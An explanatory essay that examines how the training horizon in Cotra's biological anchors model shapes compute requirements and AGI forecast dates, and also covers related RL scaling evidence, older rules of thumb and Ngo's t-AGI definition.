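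If part of the training is the same at every horizon, long horizons need less training than they would if training grew in proportion to the horizon. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a task needs 1,000,000 examples whatever the horizon, plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon, h. The right-hand column shows what a forecaster would predict by measuring the number of examples needed at h = 1 and multiplying it by h.

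| Horizon h | Examples needed | Prediction from a pure multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 2 million | 101 million |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 1.01 trillion |

The multiplier overestimates the training needed by about 50-fold at h = 100 and about 100-fold at h = 10,000. After that the error stops growing, because both columns rise in proportion to h. At long horizons, the fixed part reduces the training needed by a constant factor, but a horizon ten times longer still takes ten times as much training. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part becomes negligible for any realistic tasks.

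This result favours lower compute estimates than Cotra's, but the toy task leaves out much of what her effective horizon covers. Every answer gets an immediate reward, so rewards are never sparse. The model also never has to discover a rare sequence of actions before it receives any reward.

Their comparison between tasks fits Cotra's formula better. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digit task with h = 1, but training compute grew with model size at a similar rate on both. The difference therefore acts like a multiplier, as H does in her formula. Hilton and colleagues think a longer horizon, in a broad sense, is a plausible explanation, but they didn't separate its effect from those of other differences between Dota and recognising digits.

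### Sparse rewards

When the reward comes only at the end, learning a task can take far more training than a proportional rule predicts. Suppose a task has L steps, only one of A possible actions is right at each step, and the agent gets almost no information about which one. An agent that guesses will succeed about once in Aᴸ attempts. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of attempts needed for such a task grows at least as fast as Aᴸ. With four actions and 20 steps, Aᴸ is about a trillion.

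Landmarks greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the agent can recognise when it has finished each quarter of the task, and can learn each quarter separately, the same calculation gives 4 × 4⁵, or about 4,000 attempts. The proof therefore supports both the view that long tasks need a lot of training and Cotra's point that intermediate feedback can shorten the horizon. It also assumes that the agent can only guess. A pretrained model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete all 20 steps in about 36 per cent of its attempts, and could start learning from its successes straight away.

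OpenAI Five shows how designers can add intermediate feedback. OpenAI's own papers give longer figures for it than Cotra's 2-minute horizon and 20-minute game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives a game length of about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the system. Its horizon experiments used a baseline of 180 seconds and also tried longer values. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which is a discount horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of play.

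The horizon was therefore about a third of the length of the game, not a tenth, as Cotra's figures imply. With Cotra's 2-minute horizon and 20-minute game, a reward for winning would have about 0.005 per cent of its full weight at the start, compared with about 4 per cent for a 14-minute horizon and a 45-minute game. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, is therefore weaker evidence than Cotra believed for the claim that a system can win a long game while largely ignoring the distant future.

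But it is good evidence that a system can get useful feedback well before a long game ends. The designers gave the system extra rewards and penalties for events such as collecting resources or losing a character, which Berner and colleagues say were important for successful training. The system also learned a value function, which estimates the total future reward from the current position. If that estimate rises after an action, training can credit the action without waiting for the end of the game. The machines running the games sent data every 34 seconds of play. Even so, training took ten months and about 7 × 10²² FLOP, for a model with only 159 million parameters.

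Value functions also have a problem with long tasks, because errors in their estimates build up over a long chain of positions. A common way to train a value function is to adjust the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next, so an error in the later estimate passes back to the earlier one.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied this in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They used four difficult tasks with simulated robots, such as moving a series of cubes or guiding a humanoid through a giant maze, and recorded up to a billion steps for each, about a thousand times more than usual. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube task. Making the model up to 35 times larger wasn't enough to fix this. The methods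 solved versions with fewer objects, using data collected in the same way, so poor data probably didn't cause the failures.

A simpler test points to the build-up of errors. Systems had to learn a combination lock of 256 to 4,096 steps, where any wrong action sent them back to the start. Some updated each estimate from the position one step later, and others from the position 64 steps later. The one-step systems got worse faster as the lock became longer. At 4,096 steps, their estimates form a chain of 4,096 links, compared with 64 for the others.

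The standard methods did worse than Cotra's proportional rule, because a thousand times more data still didn't make them succeed on the longest tasks. But Park and colleagues found that methods that shorten the horizon, including this kind of longer look-ahead, made much better use of additional data. This agrees with Cotra's expectation that better techniques could reduce the training needed for long tasks. Park and colleagues note that next-token prediction doesn't accumulate errors in this way, so the failures may not carry over to language models.

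### How much a model learns from one long attempt

Developers now commonly pretrain language models and then train them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information the model receives at each stage. In pretraining, each token provides up to about 16 bits at first, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict the easier parts of text. In reinforcement learning, an attempt graded pass or fail provides at most one bit, however long the attempt is.

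An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. By the essay's guess, a model may write a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. At that length, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. An attempt provides one bit at most, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average.

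This argument is close to Cotra's proportional rule. If an attempt becomes ten times longer but still ends in a single pass or fail, each bit of information takes about ten times as much compute to obtain. This supports the view that long tasks take a lot of compute to learn. However, Ord warns that these numbers are only upper limits on what a model could learn. Scoring partial success would provide more information, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be more valuable than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that the main effect will be on breadth, with models still becoming very good at the tasks they train on but picking up fewer other skills.

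In one recent case, an agent learned to do long tasks from little feedback. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a language-model agent on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, with feedback only on the outcome of each attempt. The run took 64 GPUs 42 hours and included 259,200 attempts, which averaged 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens each. If the feedback on each attempt provided at most one bit, the whole run provided no more than about 32 kilobytes of information. The paper concludes that outcome-only training can be enough for long interactive tasks.

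This supports Kokotajlo's view that a modest amount of training on longer tasks may be enough after pretraining. But reducing the attempts per task from 32 to 8 at each training step lowered the result by 16.4 points. The paper didn't test whether 8 attempts per task would work as well if the total number of attempts stayed the same. The attempts were also about 90 times shorter than the million tokens in Ord's example, so the run doesn't show how much training an hour-long task would require.

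In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that OpenAI's reasoning models typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. This is only indirect evidence about horizons, because it compares amounts of training, not task lengths. A constant information penalty can't explain the finding, because it would multiply the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, without changing how many times more compute the next improvement takes.

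Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, letting it do so is often cheaper than training it more. But it points out that reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

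### The cost of long attempts

Long attempts can also take disproportionately more compute to run. Most language models are transformers, which compare each new token with all the tokens before it. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) gives the compute for an attempt of N tokens, after a prompt of C tokens, as proportional to N × (C + N). When N is much larger than C, doubling the length of an attempt takes about four times as much compute. Under Cotra's formula it would take only twice as much, because every subjective second is given the same amount of compute.

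Longer tasks may also require more attempts. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning becomes unstable over long interactions because the same action can lead to very different results in different attempts. It finds that the resulting variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Variance grew only linearly in the digit experiment, but the model's actions there had no effect on what happened next. If exponential growth is common in real tasks, Cotra's formula underestimates the compute needed to train directly on long ones.

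*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to work out which actions deserve credit for a result, says that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier". The variance also depends on which attempts the model tends to make, how its actions are related, and the baseline that the training method subtracts from each reward. If so, two tasks of the same length could need very different amounts of training, and so could the same task under two training methods. This is a problem for any formula based on length alone, but it doesn't show whether long tasks usually need more or less training than Cotra assumed.

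### Transfer from short tasks to long ones

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that the training method makes Cotra's horizon length hard to use. Balancing a pole gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company may take months or years to give any, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But someone who learns to run a company probably learns much of it from faster feedback. A model could also learn most of what it needs from easier or shorter tasks, so multiplying by the final task's horizon would overestimate the compute needed for training.

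The author suggests instead splitting training into phases and estimating each from its own horizon. The author hadn't tried this and didn't know how to divide a job like running a company into shorter tasks, or how much weight to give each one. Measuring the horizon directly would take careful experiments, and even leading laboratories had made mistakes in similar measurements. The author concludes that the hypothesis can't produce useful compute estimates in practice, but calls this conclusion weak. The author leans towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long tasks into short training problems.

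Newer experiments show that such techniques help. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) first trained a small language model on household tasks in a text-based world, using a common method that scores each attempt as a whole. The model succeeded at 76.7 per cent of tasks that needed at most four steps, but only 53.5 per cent of those that needed more than seven. It learned nothing from over 73 per cent of its attempts, because an attempt that completed most of a task scored no higher than one that made no progress.

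The paper's own method splits each attempt into parts at milestones and judges each part separately. In its experiments, the share of attempts that contributed to learning rose from 23.7 to 82.0 per cent, and the method's advantage was greater on longer tasks. The first result supports Cotra's concern that a longer task gives a weaker training signal, and the second supports her suggestion that intermediate feedback can strengthen it. Seven steps is still very short compared with the months or years in her argument from evolution.

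*Reasoning Cache* avoids training on long attempts. The model reasons for a limited number of tokens, writes a summary, and continues from the summary. Training adjusts only the short stretches of reasoning, but the finished model can string many of them together. With a short prompt, one attempt ten times as long as a single stretch would take about 100 times as much compute under the quadratic rule, while ten separate stretches would take about ten times as much, plus the compute for the summaries. This is close to Cotra's idea of composing short reasoning steps, and supports Kokotajlo's expectation that short training can achieve a lot. The method works only to the extent that the summaries preserve what the model needs for the next stretch.

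*h1* (2025) uses a curriculum instead, in which reinforcement learning starts with short problems and moves on to longer ones. If every step of a problem is 90 per cent reliable, a model completes a 10-step problem about 35 per cent of the time but a 50-step problem only about 0.5 per cent. Training on short problems first can make each step more reliable, and the model then succeeds more often on longer problems and has more successes to learn from.

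The theory in *h1* also includes a separate skill for each length, such as keeping track of earlier results, and assumes that training on shorter problems can't improve the skill needed for longer ones. Under that assumption, training has to include problems of every length the model is supposed to handle. This rules out transfer to longer tasks without any training on them, but not Kokotajlo's forecast, which already includes some fine-tuning on long tasks. The amount of compute then depends on how many attempts the model needs at each new length, and the assumption doesn't determine whether that number is closer to a few thousand or a few billion.

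## How much did the assumed horizon move forecast dates?

A forecaster turns a training requirement into a date by finding the year in which developers can first afford that much compute. Cotra's requirement is the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The amount developers can afford rises every year. A longer horizon raises the requirement, and the resulting delay depends on how fast the affordable amount grows.

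### From FLOP to years

Developers catch up by spending more on training, buying cheaper computation and improving their algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by Cotra's employer Open Philanthropy, multiplies these together:

Effective compute of the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If better software doubles what developers get from each FLOP, effective compute doubles too. Suppose it starts at C and grows by a constant factor g every year. It then reaches a requirement R after this many years:

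Years = log(R / C) / log(g)

In Cotra's formula, a horizon 1,000 times longer multiplies R by 1,000. This delays the forecast date by log(1,000) / log(g) years, whatever R was before.

John Crox compared forecast and actual growth in effective compute in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, using data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander relays the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Developers need about 5.4 years to make up for a horizon 1,000 times longer at the forecast rate, and about 2.9 years at the actual rate.

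Alexander's account uses the number 3.6 twice, and both uses could be right, although the repetition looks like a slip. One is the total yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected from physical compute and algorithms together. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, so 3.6-fold total growth would mean that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold. The other is Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth of physical compute alone, which gives roughly 10.7 when multiplied by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson also left out the increasing length of training runs, which could explain why physical compute grew faster than they expected.

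Constant growth is a simplification. Spending on training can't grow faster than the world economy forever, so growth could slow. It could also speed up if AI systems start doing much of the research.

### How Cotra weighted the horizons

Cotra spread her probability over several hypotheses about the compute required. The table lists them from the lowest median requirement to the highest.

| Hypothesis | Horizon, in subjective time | Weight | Running total |
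|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Not used | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 20% | 25% |
| Genome anchor | About 1 to 32 years | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 seconds | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | Not used | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | Not used | 10% | 100% |

The lifetime anchor takes the computation a human brain does while growing up and multiplies it by about a thousand. The evolution anchor uses all the computation animal brains have done since the first neurons.

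Cotra thought the medium range was most likely. She started from a horizon of several months for meta-learning, and found it plausible that researchers could shorten it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short range would mean shortening it by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000. She still gave the short range a 20 per cent probability, partly because several researchers thought that short-horizon prediction might account for most of the training compute.

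She admitted that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She put an 80 per cent chance on the long-horizon compute requirement, or less, being enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. On that view, most of the probability would be on the evolution anchor or something that needs even more compute.

To get dates, Cotra calculated what share of this distribution fell within the compute affordable each year. She assumed that if the requirement exceeded even the evolution anchor, nobody would build transformative AI this century. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts lists her results as an 8 per cent chance by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

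The weights assign 35 per cent of the probability to hypotheses that need less compute than the medium horizon and 35 per cent to hypotheses that need more. The overall median is therefore close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, although the distributions overlap and the match isn't exact.

This allows a rough reconstruction of the date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which leaves a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would close the gap by about 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. Closing it in 2052 implies average growth of about 2.4-fold a year, so her projected growth must have slowed after the early years.

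The next table repeats the calculation with horizons 1,000 times shorter and longer, and with the growth rates from Crox's report card.

| Horizon | Gap in 2020 | 2.4-fold growth | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times shorter | 9 orders of magnitude | 2044 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium | 12 orders of magnitude | 2052 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 1,000 times longer | 15 orders of magnitude | 2059 | 2047 | 2035 |

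A thousandfold change in the assumed horizon moves the forecast date by about eight years in the column with the slowest growth in effective compute, and by about three years in the column with the fastest.

### New evidence and shorter horizons

In 2022, DeepMind researchers changed the estimate of how much data a large model needs. They trained over 400 language models and found that the best use of a compute budget is to increase data in proportion to parameters, according to nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger, after training on four times as much data with the same compute.

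This changes the exponent a in Cotra's formula from 0.8 to 1, so the model needs more data points. The horizon is still a separate multiplier.

In the discussion under the post, the digit experiment's lead author, Jacob Hilton, estimated that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, it needs ten times more compute than Cotra's exponent implies, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. He thought this would delay her forecast by a few years, for anyone who trusted that part of her model. Her central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, which reduces the correction to about 4.4-fold, or between one and two years at growth rates of 2.4 to 3.6 times a year.

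Kokotajlo objected that the discovery should bring AI closer, since developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real date but not about Cotra's forecast. Her forecast assumes a fixed model size, based on the brain's computation, so it doesn't give an earlier date when a smaller model performs equally well. He also noted that she had already given substantial probability to data growing in proportion to parameters, so her median would move less than the simple calculation suggests.

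The DeepMind experiments used text, where feedback comes after every token. They did not test whether a larger model also needs proportionately more data points when each one lasts an hour or a month.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave a 15 per cent chance of it arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, surprisingly fast progress, and the possibility of training with short horizons.

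The lower bar and the shorter horizon are related. Cotra expected long horizons mainly because transformative AI would need to learn as efficiently as people do. A less demanding kind of transformative AI might not need to, so developers could train it on shorter problems.

Her original short-horizon median is about 3,000 times lower than her medium-horizon one. Switching completely from medium to short would bring the date forward by about six years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or nine at 2.4-fold, out of a total change of about twelve years. A partial switch would contribute less, and the other reasons would have to account for the rest.

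### When AI speeds up its own development

Users of Davidson's model enter the total compute needed to train AGI, so any assumption about the horizon is included in that number rather than entered separately. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which corresponds to a horizon in Cotra's medium range.

The model adds a feedback loop, in which AI systems take over part of the research and so increase the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (The 2053 is Cotra's date, which Epoch AI gives as 2052.)

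AI systems could help developers meet the higher compute requirement of a longer horizon, but how much this feedback loop helps depends on where the extra compute is needed. Davidson's model includes an effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed for an AI that could do all cognitive tasks to that needed for one that could do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. If a longer horizon raises the total requirement a thousandfold and the gap stays the same, the 20 per cent level also takes a thousand times more compute.

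Developers would have to add most of those extra three orders of magnitude of compute before AI could help them much, so the delay would be nearly as long as it would be without the feedback loop. A longer horizon would cause a shorter delay only if it widened the gap, so that some of the extra compute came after AI had begun to speed up research.

### How long a text has to pass as human

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach estimates how much compute a language model would need before people couldn't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. The estimate depends on how much text has to pass as a scientist's, and doesn't use the size of the brain or the length of a training problem.

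Convergence Analysis' 2024 guide to the method, *Now THIS is forecasting*, explains it as a game in which a judge reads text from either a scientist or a model until they are 90 per cent sure which wrote it. The more text the judge needs, the better the model. Epoch AI set the threshold at about the length of a scientific paper, assuming that a model that can pass for a scientist over that length is as good at science as a human scientist.

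A human judge notices less than an ideal one, so Epoch AI also included a slowdown factor. If an ideal judge needs 25 chess moves to recognise a machine and a person is ten times slower, the person needs 250 moves. Most chess games end within 100, so in practice the person couldn't recognise the machine.

An AI that can pass as a scientist may not be a competent one, since writing something that looks like a good paper may be easier than doing the research. If so, the threshold is too low. Epoch AI treats its result as an upper limit on the compute needed, because AI could transform science in other ways before it could imitate a scientist this well.

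The length of text affects the result much more than H does in Cotra's formula. The evidence that an ideal judge gets from each token is proportional to the model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error that more training could remove. To pass for ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the excess loss. DeepMind's scaling law puts that loss at:

Excess loss = 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

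where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With the best balance between N and D, excess loss falls only as training compute to the power 0.15. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes about 3 million times as much compute, compared with ten times as much for a tenfold longer horizon in Cotra's formula.

Convergence Analysis raised the threshold in Epoch AI's interactive model tenfold, from about one paper to ten, which moved the median date from 2033 to 2057. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer horizon would add less than two years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

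The results are also sensitive to how well people judge. Epoch AI's slowdown factor, which is how many times slower people are than an ideal judge, ranged from 6.6 to 433 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 100 moved the median forecast to 2039, and a range of two to five moved it to 2076. Better judges have the same effect as a longer text, because each token must contain less evidence that a model wrote it.

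Even the scaling law was uncertain. In April 2024, Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's calculation and got different exponents, 0.35 and 0.37. With Epoch's exponents, ten times as much text takes about 360,000 times as much compute, about a ninth of the increase under DeepMind's. When Convergence Analysis put the new law into a different version of the model, the median forecast moved from 2054 to 2044.

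Length plays a similar part in the two forecasts but measures different things. In the Direct Approach, the model still trains by next-token prediction, and the long text is a test of what it can do after training. The method therefore assumes that enough training on a very short horizon can produce coherent work over thousands of words, which is one of the points on which Kokotajlo and Cotra disagree.

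### Why the 2020 forecast now looks late

Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, which moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research and development, and so cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together, the changes moved the date to about 2030. Alexander reports this date in Astral Codex Ten but mentions only the growth rates. He concludes that Cotra's main mistake was about algorithmic progress. She and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were fairly close.

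Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet do so on a transformative task. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead. He says that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, and that progress has been faster on harder tasks at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

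The reconstruction above supports his conclusion. With the horizon unchanged, replacing a yearly algorithmic gain of 1.3-fold with 3-fold would raise average growth from 2.4-fold to about 5.5-fold, and developers would close the twelve-order gap in 2036 instead of 2052. Using the full 10.7-fold rate brings the date to 2032, though this assumes that spending keeps rising quickly for the whole period.

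Alexander also argues that the horizon made little difference. He points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving an estimate close to that of a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, which he considers the most plausible. He adds that the differences between horizons are small over a range of twelve orders of magnitude, whereas errors in estimating algorithmic progress compound every year.

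The first of these arguments is sound. With 35 per cent of the weight on either side of the medium-horizon hypothesis, removing the other hypotheses would barely move the median. Alexander believes, partly because of METR's measurements, that the true horizon is somewhere between seconds and years. If he is right, Cotra's central estimate needed little correction.

The assumed horizon can move forecast dates more than the second argument implies. At 3.6-fold annual growth, going from the middle of the short range to the middle of the long range adds about 11 years. Correcting the growth rate to 10.7-fold removes about 10 years from the time needed to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The horizon had little effect on Cotra's error because her weights put the median near the middle of the horizon range. A forecaster confident of a short or long horizon would have got a very different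 date.

The effect of an error in the growth rate also depends on the size of the remaining gap. Correcting growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year moves the forecast date about 0.8 years earlier for every order of magnitude in the gap. This shift is larger than the one from a thousandfold error in the horizon only when the gap exceeds about 6.5 orders of magnitude, and in 2020 the gap was nearly twice that.

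Crox could check the growth rates against data, but nobody can yet check the requirement, and it mattered at least as much in the updated model. The lower requirement alone would have moved the date to 2032, further than the growth rates did. A shorter horizon could explain a lower requirement. A forecast date can be too late because the requirement is too high or because the growth rate is too low, and we can't tell which from the date alone. Alexander supports the corrected forecast of 2030 by noting that it "matches the current vibes", but this compares it with other forecasts, not with when AGI arrives.

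Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism that Alexander endorses. Cotra's model treated algorithmic efficiency and the time for computing prices to halve as single values instead of distributions, while her horizons covered nine orders of magnitude. Her forecast therefore allowed for a wide range of possible requirements but not for the chance that developers would reach them much faster than she expected, which helps explain why it gave only an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030.

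## What is a t-AGI, and which older rules of thumb does it resemble?

Ngo's definition of t-AGI uses a duration to describe what a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon describes a training problem. Several older rules of thumb also related what machines or brains can do to the time people need for a task, but they covered only tasks that take up to about a second.

### The hundred-step rule

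In the 1980s Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, used human reaction times to work out what sort of computer a brain could be. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons need a few milliseconds for each basic operation. If an operation takes 5 milliseconds, half a second allows only 100 in a row. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) call this the hundred-step rule in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, and point out that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general.

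The rule limits how many steps the brain can take one after another, but not its total computation, since about 100 billion neurons can work at the same time. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used it to reject theories in which the brain fetches and carries out stored instructions one by one, like an ordinary computer, because such a brain would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

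This was a test for theories of the brain, and Feldman applied it only to simple behaviours. It rules out far fewer theories when the task is longer, because at 5 milliseconds a step, an hour allows 720,000 consecutive steps.

### Sutskever's tenth of a second

In January 2015, Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, applied the same reasoning to machines in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. He observed that a neuron fires at most 100 times a second, so it can fire only about ten times in 0.1 seconds. Each layer of an artificial neural network works on the output of the one before, so a layer corresponds to one step. He concluded that a large network with 10 layers can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds. Researchers could already train networks of 10 to 20 layers.

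In an interview later that year, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), Sutskever said that the argument was old and that he had seen a paper on it from the early 1980s. He didn't name the paper, but one that Feldman published with Dana Ballard in 1982 would fit. Sutskever also said that the argument had motivated his work on image recognition with Alex Krizhevsky, which led to AlexNet. *Overview* (Guerzhoy, 2016) presented the argument to students at the University of Toronto under the heading "The Deep Learning Hypothesis", in slides it credits to Sutskever.

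The argument assumes that an artificial neuron can do at least as much as a real one. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this assumption and calls the conclusion "extraordinarily dubious". Sutskever conceded in 2015 that the assumption was a plausible hypothesis and not a scientific fact, because real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones.

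Even if the assumption holds, the argument shows only that a suitable network exists. Training still has to find the right connection strengths. Within that limit, if even one person in the world had learned to do a highly complex task in a fraction of a second, Sutskever took this as convincing evidence that a large network could do it too.

Sutskever's rule becomes less useful for longer tasks because the network has to get deeper. At 100 layers per second of human thought, a one-minute task would need 6,000 layers and a one-hour task 360,000. He told Beyer that models that can do more sequential steps should be even more successful, but he didn't say how long a task they might handle. Today's language models get extra steps by running the whole network again for every token they write, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of a computation in the same way.

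### Ng's one-second rule

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng, who led the AI team at the Chinese internet company Baidu, offered business executives the rule that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples include spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

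Ng doesn't explain why he chose one second as the limit, but his article suggests a reason. Nearly all the recent progress had come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from many examples to turn an input into a simple response. A program that tags photos, for instance, needed tens or hundreds of thousands of pictures labeled by whether they contained people.

Examples like these are quick to make when the task is short. Someone who needs a second per picture can label 100,000 pictures in about 28 hours. If each example took an hour, the same number would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Ng also noted that human intelligence involves much more than turning inputs into quick responses, and that nobody yet had a clear path to machines that could do the rest.

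His rule applies to one task at a time. A company could follow it and automate a hundred one-second tasks with a hundred separate systems, each able to do only its own task. A 1-second AGI, in Ngo's sense, is a single system that does most of what people can do in a second.

### What the definition requires

By 2023 one language model could attempt thousands of different tasks, and it had become harder to say which systems were "general". In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo proposes treating AGI as a continuous scale instead of a threshold. A system is a t-AGI if it beats "most human experts who are given time t" on most cognitive tasks.

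The definition uses "most" twice, once for tasks and once for experts. A reader asked whether a system would have to reach the 50th percentile or the 99th on each task, and another replied that both thresholds seem to be 50 per cent. On that reading, a system has to outperform more than half of the experts on more than half of the tasks. If there were 100 tasks, it could be hopeless at 49 of them and still qualify. A t-AGI therefore need not be an AGI in the usual sense, however long t is.

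The time t limits how long the experts may work. It isn't necessarily the length of the task, since people can do many tasks faster but less well. An expert will usually write a better essay in a week than in an hour, so a system might beat the one-hour essay but not the one-week essay.

Taken literally, the definition has a loophole. Nobody can write an essay in one second, so a system that produces any readable paragraph beats every expert given only a second. It could qualify as a 1-second AGI by winning many long tasks by default. Ngo's examples avoid this problem because, for each value of t, they include only things that people can do in roughly that time.

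However, this means the set of tasks changes with t. If it stayed the same, every 1-hour AGI would also be a 1-minute AGI, because experts do no better with a minute than with an hour. Since the tasks change, a 1-hour AGI might not be a 1-minute AGI. Similarly, a system might write excellent reports that would take an expert a day and still be poor at answering questions about a short video.

### From a second to a year

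These are some of Ngo's examples of what a system would have to do better than most experts.

| Time t | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer a trivia question; recognise whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text; blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam; diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Review a scientific paper; negotiate a business deal |
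| 1 month | Found a startup; write a new operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

On Ngo's scale, a 1-hour AGI has to learn the rules of a new game, a 1-day AGI has to become proficient at playing one, and a 1-month AGI has to become proficient in a new field. Moving up the scale therefore requires an AGI to learn faster as well as work for longer.

The post doesn't specify whether a day means 24 hours or a working day. In a comment, Ngo counts a day as roughly 10,000 seconds. That is closer to an eight-hour working day (28,800 seconds) than to a full day (86,400 seconds), so he seems to have working time in mind.

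Ngo ends the scale at a year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into subtasks. In his view, people can do these subtasks without understanding the whole project, although that understanding often helps.

A ten-year project probably becomes harder to split up as the pieces get shorter. If it could be split into day-long pieces as easily as year-long ones, a 1-day AGI could do nearly everything. But a programmer with one day to work on a large operating system may spend most of it learning how the existing code works. Ngo's scale assumes that a year is long enough for this problem to become small and that a month is not, but he gives no evidence for putting the boundary there. The boundary might also move, since an AI that could read and remember all the code at once would lose less time taking over a short piece of work.

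### Computation, experts and groups

Ngo sets aside how many copies of an AI may run on a task and for how long. He suggests that a principled approach might ask what fraction of the world's compute the task needs, but he expects this to matter little. He thinks the hard part in most cases is being able to do the task at all, and that an AI with that ability will almost always need only a negligible fraction of the world's compute.

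The omission matters more for reasoning models, which do better when they compute for longer before answering. The same model could be a 1-hour AGI with little compute and a 1-day AGI with much more. A system also still qualifies as a t-AGI if it costs a thousand times as much as the expert it beats, although nobody would use it at that price. One reader proposed stating the AI's power consumption and running time alongside the human time, while another preferred to count FLOP.

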